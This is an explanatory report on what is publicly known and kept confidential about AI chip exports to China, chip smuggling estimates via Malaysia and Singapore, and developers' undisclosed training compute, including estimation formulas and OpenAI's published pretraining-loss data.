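A company that wants to send a controlled chip to China applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires BIS to withhold the application, the licence and any information about the decision from the public. The clause also covers evidence from investigations, information that BIS obtains through its reporting and record-keeping rules, and companies' requests for advice on how the rules classify a product.

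The clause triggers the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for information protected by another statute. BIS can therefore refuse a request by showing that a record came from licensing or enforcement, which leaves a requester little to contest in court. The clause has no time limit, unlike a classification decision, but the secretary of commerce can release information by deciding that disclosure is in the national interest.

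The promise of confidentiality is meant to keep exporters candid about their customers, prices and product plans. Congress made a similar promise in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)* lists that clause among statutes that agencies cited to deny records requests. The clause did not stop the Commerce Department from sharing information with other federal agencies, according to the Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*.

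BIS cannot use the current clause to keep anything from Congress. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can ask for any licence file. But members may not publish what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

### What becomes public anyway

BIS publishes its rules and the Entity List, so outsiders know which chips need a licence and which buyers it will normally turn down. Under the January 15 notice (Federal Register, 2026), BIS would consider a chip for China case by case only if its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" (TPP) was below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H200 has more memory but the same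 speed, so it also qualifies, and no chip under the limit can count as more than 1.33 H100e.

Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that exporters must have a third party test the product in the United States, identify customers' remote users in certain countries, and certify that US customers have enough supply. These requirements are public, but outsiders cannot read the evidence that exporters submit to meet them.

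BIS can also impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, now needed a licence because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The public learned of the restriction from securities filings by Nvidia and AMD, whose MI308 chip was also affected, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

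Nvidia's reported revenue is another source for quantities, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate legal sales to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts Chinese imports of the H20 before the restriction at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, so this implies roughly 1.5 million chips at around $12,000 each.

An August 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year, starting by August 19, 2026. The reports must give details only for buyers that are on the Entity List or a similar list of military end users and are in China or another arms-embargoed country. For each application involving these buyers, the report must give the applicant, the end user, the goods, their estimated value and BIS's decision. It must also give the date, place and result of each check on how the buyers use the goods. Steptoe's *Trump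 Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law* (2025) notes that only the aggregate statistics may become public. BIS does not license H200s for organisations on the Entity List, so even the reports to Congress may not itemise the largest chip sales.

### What congressional committees have released

The most detailed figures on chip licences came from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which used its power to publish them. On November 19, 2026, the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of data on Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications to export chips to China. It said Mast was exercising his own authority, although the statute gives the decision to the full committee.

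Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved 879,868, or 26%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Each chip is equivalent to 1 to 1.33 H100e, so the approvals amount to 880,000 to 1.17 million H100e, at least ten times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. Nvidia and AMD could each sell about 75,000 chips to Tencent or its subsidiary and about 75,000 to ByteDance or its subsidiary. The repeated number looks like a limit on how many chips each supplier can sell to each customer.

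Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the US approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, together 31% of the total. All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, which is separate from the Entity List. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. The department replied that its January rule added significant security requirements.

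An approval only permits a shipment, and the Hindustan Times reports that the disclosed orders had the status "not shipped". FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences, but gave no figure. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The licence data therefore put an upper limit on legal exports for those months but give little indication of how many chips arrived.

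BIS made the same point about earlier releases. In October 2021 Michael McCaul, then the committee's senior Republican, published data showing 301 licences worth almost $103 billion for suppliers to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported BIS's objection that an "arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicise licensing. In 2023 McCaul released totals for the first quarter of 2022, when BIS approved 192 of 242 applications to supply blacklisted Chinese companies, for more than $23 billion. Reuters' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023) reported BIS's response that licences generally last four years and that companies do not fully use a substantial number of them. This is a better reason to publish shipments alongside approvals than to publish neither.

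The Commerce Department has disclosed more about chip exports to the Gulf. In November 2025 it announced that G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The announcement mentioned security and reporting conditions but did not describe them. A November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts transactions involving only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exempt sales produce no licence file for a committee to request.

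### Tariff codes and shipment records

Customs services sort goods by tariff codes whose first six digits are the same in most countries. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia classifies its servers under code 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30. The first code covers computer processing units of every kind, so a server with eight AI chips, which can cost several hundred thousand dollars, is counted in the same total as an ordinary office server. The second covers computer parts, including circuit boards and cases.

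Analysts differ on which customs codes to count when measuring the AI trade. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8542.31 for chips and 8471.80 for servers. Its 2023 chip total of $304 billion includes processors for phones and cars and is far more than the world spent on AI chips that year. Nvidia uses a different code for servers.

The United States classifies goods more finely, with ten-digit codes. *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to decide which of these codes cover goods for building and running AI infrastructure. By this measure, such goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025 and had grown by 73% since 2023, while other imports grew by 3%. A few misclassified codes could not explain a trend this large, but the category is much broader than AI chips.

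Trade records also miss chips built into other goods. The US reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 3% of the world total, but AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the country must import about 15% of global production. Most of the difference presumably arrives inside phones, servers and other finished products. AEI also notes that United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so a chip shipped through Hong Kong to Shenzhen is counted twice in world exports.

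A record of an individual shipment is much more informative than a monthly total because it may name the sender, the recipient and the product. US exporters file these records electronically, but eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* restricts them to official use. US law does make some information from ships' cargo manifests public, but in 2020 a federal appeals court held in *Panjiva v. US Customs and Border Protection* that this rule does not cover aircraft manifests. AI chips are light and expensive and usually travel by air, so most of them do not appear in the public manifests.

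American records would be incomplete even if they were open. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and many are put into servers there and shipped to customers elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. The H200s for China are an exception because they must be tested in the US. If Nvidia shipped them in large numbers, US export totals to China under the relevant customs codes should rise.

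Some other governments release or sell shipment records, or tolerate companies that do. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) used export data to identify six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. In one case, Etron Vietnam sent chips to the similarly named Suzhou Etron in July and October 2024.

C4ADS found 50 chip shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, almost two-thirds of the total. It also reports that some valuable shipments had round-number declared values and no recorded weight or freight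 cost. Chips may have gone to Vietnam legitimately for testing at plants there, but that does not explain why they then went to Hong Kong.

These records are the most specific evidence of diversion in any customs data, though the quantities are small. At $30,000 per chip, the average price in the Chinese university purchases that C4ADS found, $13.4 million would buy about 450 chips. Researchers can find only shipments whose sender wrote "Nvidia" or a model name on the form, so they would miss those of a careful smuggler who left these out.

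### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures

Mirror statistics can reveal trade that one country has failed to record. Every export from one country should also be an import in another, so researchers can compare the two countries' figures for the same goods. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for servers. China recorded imports of $3.8 billion from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports to China of only $0.6 billion.

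Smuggling would make China's recorded imports from Malaysia exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China. A smuggler in Malaysia has to hide the goods from customs officers because the country has required a permit for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. The buyer in China breaks no Chinese law by owning the chips and may want accurate import papers for tax purposes.

Malaysian customs officers have caught people doing this. In June 2026 they found 72 servers with AI chips declared as "computer components" in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to *Customs Department Seizes RM52.9 Million In AI Chips At KLIA*. In October they seized another 30, also falsely declared. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials link the suspected network to seizures worth over $25 million. That is less than 1% of the gap. Officials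 have not named the destination of either shipment.

Ordinary differences in bookkeeping could also explain part of the gap:

- **Freight and insurance.** Import values usually include them and export values do not. For goods as valuable as servers they add a few per cent, so they cannot turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion.
- **Timing.** A server that leaves in December may arrive in January. This affects only shipments at the edges of a two-year period, and air freight takes days.
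- **Classification.** Malaysia might count a partly assembled server as parts while China counts it as a server. Adding the codes for parts to both sides of the comparison would show how much this matters.
- **Goods in transit.** Countries often leave goods that only pass through out of their export figures. This would be innocent bookkeeping, but the goods could still be restricted chips.
- **Rules of origin.** China attributes imports to the country that made them. An exporting country records the next known destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server through Singapore, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Singapore.

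The rules of origin are the most serious alternative explanation to smuggling because Malaysia has a large server industry. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the state of Johor since 2023, and that Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. At an assumed $100,000 per rack, Super Micro could fill the gap with ordinary servers in less than seven months. Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by country of origin, so a researcher could check how many Malaysian servers reached China through Hong Kong.

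The same rule also complicates the argument that the $3.8 billion includes smuggled servers. If someone forwards a Taiwanese server through Malaysia and the buyer declares it honestly, China should record it as an import from Taiwan. Smuggled servers would therefore be part of the total only if a Malaysian plant assembled them or the importer gave Malaysia as the origin.

The average value per server would be a useful further check, since a server with eight AI chips costs many times as much as an ordinary one. If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases (about $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e). The mismatch is strong evidence that Malaysian export figures miss a large trade in servers, but much weaker evidence of what those servers contained.

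Malaysia's imports also rose sharply. Taiwanese data showed $6.45 billion of what analysts took to be AI hardware shipped there in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The figures came from a post on X, and the analysts inferred the contents from tariff codes. Smugglers may have bought some of this hardware, but cloud companies were building data centres in Malaysia at the time. Buyers also had reason to hurry, because a US rule that would have limited exports to many countries was due to take effect on May 15.

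### Estimates of the total smuggled

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the broader estimates begin with the cases that have come to light and scale them up. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, devotes part of CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* to why detailed data are hard to collect under existing laws. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI produced its own in April 2026. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians, with 90% ranges in brackets:

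| Source | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

CNAS multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and rounds its median estimate to 140,000 chips. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI, which adopted much of the CNAS model, assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips, which multiply to about 118,000, close to the CNAS figure. But the range for sales per seller is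 so wide that the total could easily be several times larger or smaller.

Epoch AI's second estimate, from the export side, uses a list of alleged diversions totalling 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In the larger, US prosecutors charged people at Super Micro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the servers to China, though they allege that most of the front company's purchases went there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and accounts for 111,000 H100e.

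A simplified version of the calculation runs as follows:

1. Count three-quarters of the Super Micro total, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range of half to all of it, which gives 106,000 H100e.
2. Count half of the Megaspeed total, because the chips may not have gone to China at all, which gives 56,000.
3. Add 30,000 for the smaller cases, for a total of 192,000.
4. Multiply by 0.8 to allow for false or exaggerated reports, which leaves about 153,000.
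5. Divide by 0.25, the assumed share of smuggling that anyone detects, which gives about 610,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of 530,000. The result depends most on the last step, which applies an assumed detection rate. A rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and 80% would give about 190,000. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, since it has no direct evidence on chip smuggling.

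The estimate from the sellers' side has a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two models, which gave a combined median of about 660,000 and a narrower range than either model alone. Averaging reduces uncertainty only to the extent that the models' errors differ. The models share some cases and depend on the same few journalistic investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the published range. The agreement between the three organisations is also weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work.

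The lower end is easier to defend. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that smugglers moved more than the roughly 300,000 H100e in the alleged cases, because many other cases must have gone undetected. This is plausible, but it assumes that undetected smuggling outweighs any exaggeration in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Further charges support that assumption. In October 2026 US prosecutors accused the owner of a computer supplier of conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that one alleged shipment contained 27 servers worth about $7.6 million.

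If the median is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. BIS approved licences for even more over the following months, but the companies did not ship all the chips.

### Megaspeed's missing chips and its owners

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 possibly diverted chips is the difference between these two numbers. Some of those chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

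The Information later alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix had helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, according to Outlook India. Reuters could not verify this. The number exceeds Megaspeed's known imports, so other companies or later shipments must account for some of it. The Information named H100s, H200s and A100s, while Epoch AI believes that most of the missing Megaspeed chips are newer Blackwell models, so the two allegations may concern largely separate shipments. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

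Megaspeed's ownership matters even if every chip is still in Southeast Asia, because US rules restrict exports of advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. C4ADS examined corporate records and found several connected owners who "may have ties" to China. That is far from proof that a Chinese company controls Megaspeed, and nominee shareholders can hide the real owner from a corporate register. Singapore's government says its investigation is continuing. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud. Its police have charged four people and four companies with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

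### National shares and rented chips

Customs data are more reliable for comparing countries than for proving smuggling, because an error of a few billion dollars matters less in a much larger total. In October 2026 Epoch AI combined customs records with estimates of domestic production and found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The calculation has to subtract exports from imports, since hardware can cross the same border more than once as it moves from chip factory to server assembly plant to data centre. These repeated crossings are a particular problem for the US, because Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of its trade in AI-related products.

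The smuggling study allows a rough check on the estimate of China's share. It puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, which implies that China has about 9% of the world's total. The two estimates are consistent, although they cover different periods and come from the same organisation.

All these figures describe where chips are, but a Chinese company can use chips in another country without importing them. Someone in Shenzhen can log in to a data centre in Johor that bought its Nvidia chips legally. When connections are too slow to transfer large amounts of data, people can carry it by hand. Fortune (2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models there and take the models home.

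Such a rental creates no mismatch in mirror statistics, because the chips enter Malaysia and stay there. Epoch AI's national shares count the chips as Malaysia's, and its smuggling estimate explicitly excludes them. Until November 2026, licence records could also miss such rentals, because BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the provider did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

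A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, now requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That limit equals about 760 H100e, at 15,832 TPP per H100. The rule also covers chips already in a data centre if their use changes, and it requires licences for many shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule has already affected business. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips.

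BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. These records could show who rents the chips, but if BIS obtains them, section 1761(h) will keep them from the public, as it does licence applications.

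## Training compute that developers no longer publish

A model's training compute is the amount of calculation used to train it. Leading developers once published this figure, or gave enough detail for readers to work it out, but most now keep it secret. Licences and customs records can show roughly how many AI chips a country has, but not how much compute a company used to train a particular model. Governments collect some of the missing figures, usually under rules that stop them from publishing them.

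### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's language model GPT-3, disclosed almost everything an outsider would need. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One table breaks the text down by source, and another gives the training compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

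OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits all of these figures, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One chart plots the model's prediction errors against training compute, but only on a relative scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1. OpenAI states that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models with at most a ten-thousandth of that compute, without disclosing the absolute amount.

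Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety for withholding training details at the time. This is plausible because a rival who knows both a model's compute and its performance can judge how efficient the developer's methods are. The safety argument is stronger for withholding details of the training method than for withholding the compute total, which does not show how to build the model.

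Large AI companies still usually withhold training compute for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* from IT之家, which covers a partial exception. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them far less. He said that outsiders generally overestimate the figure and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He acknowledged that the disclosure would hurt Anthropic competitively. But he gave only an upper limit for "most" models, so outsiders still can't tell how much compute any particular model took.

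The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help run, has scored developers' openness since 2023. Companies satisfied 17% of its compute indicators in October 2023 and 51% in May 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). The improvement came from new information that companies disclosed through the index. Overall scores improved unevenly, with AI21 Labs rising from 25 to 75 points and OpenAI from 48 to 49.

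*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall comes from a change in the test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. IBM still got 95, the highest score in any edition. Stanford (2025) concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. IBM's score supports this, although IBM has less to lose from disclosure than the companies competing to build the most capable model.

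### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. The formula leaves out some smaller computations that depend on the length of the text the model processes at once.

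Meta published the inputs for its model Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. The match confirms the arithmetic, but Meta may have used the same formula.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed of one chip × time × utilisation

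Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve, given that they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. According to Meta's documentation, training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, whose peak speed at 16-bit precision is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%. This gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% to 25% more than the first method. Lost time can explain much of the difference. In one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions, and the chips did useful work for a little over 90% of the time. Some of the chip-hours may also have gone to later stages of training.

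Two methods that agree this closely make a good check, but for a closed model, one that its developer offers only as a service, most of the inputs are missing:

| Input | Llama 3.1 405B | Typical closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | Unpublished; price and response speed give weak clues |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | Unpublished |
| Chips | Up to 16,384 H100s | Sometimes announced or leaked, often only for a whole site |
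| Time | 30.84 million chip-hours | Guesses from release dates and news reports |
| Utilisation | 38–43% | Guesses from other companies' published runs |

Developers who let people download a model cannot hide its number of parameters, since anyone can count them in the file. But the formula needs the number of parameters used for each token, which in many newer models is much smaller than the total. These models consist of separate parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give a result 18 times too high.

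The first formula also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The compute for this stage depends on how much text the model generates during it, a figure companies rarely publish. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining.

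### How the errors multiply

A leak can narrow the range considerably. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If the leak is accurate and utilisation was between 30% and 45%, training GPT-4 took 1.8 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

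Without a leak, the errors in an estimate of training compute multiply. Suppose an outsider knows only that a company used between 50,000 and 200,000 chips for two to four months at 25% to 45% utilisation, and cannot tell whether it trained at 16-bit precision or at 8-bit precision, which doubles the peak speed. The highest possible estimate is then 4 × 2 × 1.8 × 2, or about 29, times the lowest. If the four errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, and a more realistic range is about sixfold, which is still too wide to show whether a model is above or below most legal thresholds.

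The number of chips is often the hardest input to determine because outsiders don't know which machine the developer used. Pilz and colleagues could suggest a machine for only about half of the largest known training runs.

Knowing where a model was trained would not reveal its training compute either, because the largest sites can now complete a big training run quickly. With about a million H100e and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the Abilene campus could perform 10^26 operations in about 70 hours at 16-bit precision, or 35 hours at 8-bit. A company with access to such a site could train a model with far less compute than the site's size suggests, and use the rest of the time for experiments or to serve customers. This may be one reason outsiders overestimated Claude's training compute.

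Extrapolating from earlier models can overestimate a new model's training compute. Each new GPT model had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the previous one, according to Transformer, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that a 10^27 FLOP run would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. The company also needed those chips to answer users' questions and run experiments.

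### Figures that governments receive in confidence

The US government briefly required companies to report their largest training runs. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected it, and what its safety tests had found. They also had to report the location and total capacity of any AI computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second, which is the capacity of about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision.

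These reports were not intended for publication. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish information that a company submits in confidence, unless the president decides that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the bureau had adopted the rule.

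The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) requires more detailed records. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must document their training and give the documents to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The documents must include the number of parameters, the training compute, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The AI Office can therefore request enough information to fill in most of the table above for a closed model, but the public normally won't see the numbers.

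The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, which has to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's presence on the list suggests that its training compute exceeds the threshold, though the Commission can also designate a model for other reasons. The list doesn't show by how much a model exceeds the threshold.

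EU rules make less information about data centres' energy use public than the law behind them seemed to require. The *Energy Efficiency Directive* (2023) required member states to make operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power publish their energy and water use, with an exception for trade secrets. In March 2024 the Commission adopted a more detailed regulation that created a European database for these reports. It requires the Commission and member states to keep each data centre's figures confidential, so the public gets only totals by country and for the whole EU.

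The clause turned an exception that an operator might have had to justify into a blanket rule. The investigative journalism group Investigate Europe reported in 2026 that Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope had asked for such a clause during the Commission's consultation, and that the final text closely followed their wording.

The case for secrecy is weaker for a site's annual electricity use than for training compute. The figure reveals little about any one model, especially if several customers share the building. Publishing it would let outsiders check the estimates they now make by counting cooling fans, and residents and grid planners have an obvious interest in it.

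California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not require developers to publish how many operations they used. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing and roughly why, which is more than they can learn from the EU database.

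Secrecy about compute also makes it hard to tell whom the California law covers. Only the developer knows whether a model has crossed the 10^26 threshold, and McCandlish's disclosure showed that a model below it can be among the most capable in the world. According to IT之家, he said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which it expects would affect it more than most of its competitors. A lower threshold would cover more models, but outsiders still could not check whether a model had crossed it.

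### OpenAI's pretraining loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of internal data. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, charts how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that AI companies typically treat such data as closely guarded trade secrets. Pachocki acknowledged that the chart gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. He published it because he wants developers to agree not to exceed certain limits, based partly on this measure, until they can monitor their models better.

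The measure is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. OpenAI gives a model text that was not in its training data, in this case some of the company's own code, and records the probability the model assigns to each correct next token. The loss is the negative average of the logarithms of these probabilities, so a perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

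Two days later the research organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to the chart's scores by release date, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not released. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, OpenAI's models would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

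Others could then use the same data to challenge the interpretation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Loss would then fall quickly even if research had not sped up. The individual scores fit this explanation quite well. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, loss fell by 0.08 in less than a year and a half, much faster than METR's average for the whole period before 2026. It then barely moved for a long time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure almost three years later.

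OpenAI also attributes the recent acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research. Outsiders cannot test this because its post does not give the parameter count, training tokens, chips or compute for any of the models. If they knew the compute, they could see how much of each improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. The loss alone does not show this, because both lower it.

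Outsiders cannot reproduce the scores either, since the test consists of OpenAI's private code. Mowshowitz notes that the test set is small, and mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o dividing text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could distort the trend.

Microsoft is an exception because OpenAI let it use the test. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two companies split text into tokens in the same way. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, does not generally consider different laboratories' scores directly comparable. He has suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token, which would remove one obstacle to comparison. Companies would still need a test that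 all of them could run and none had trained on.

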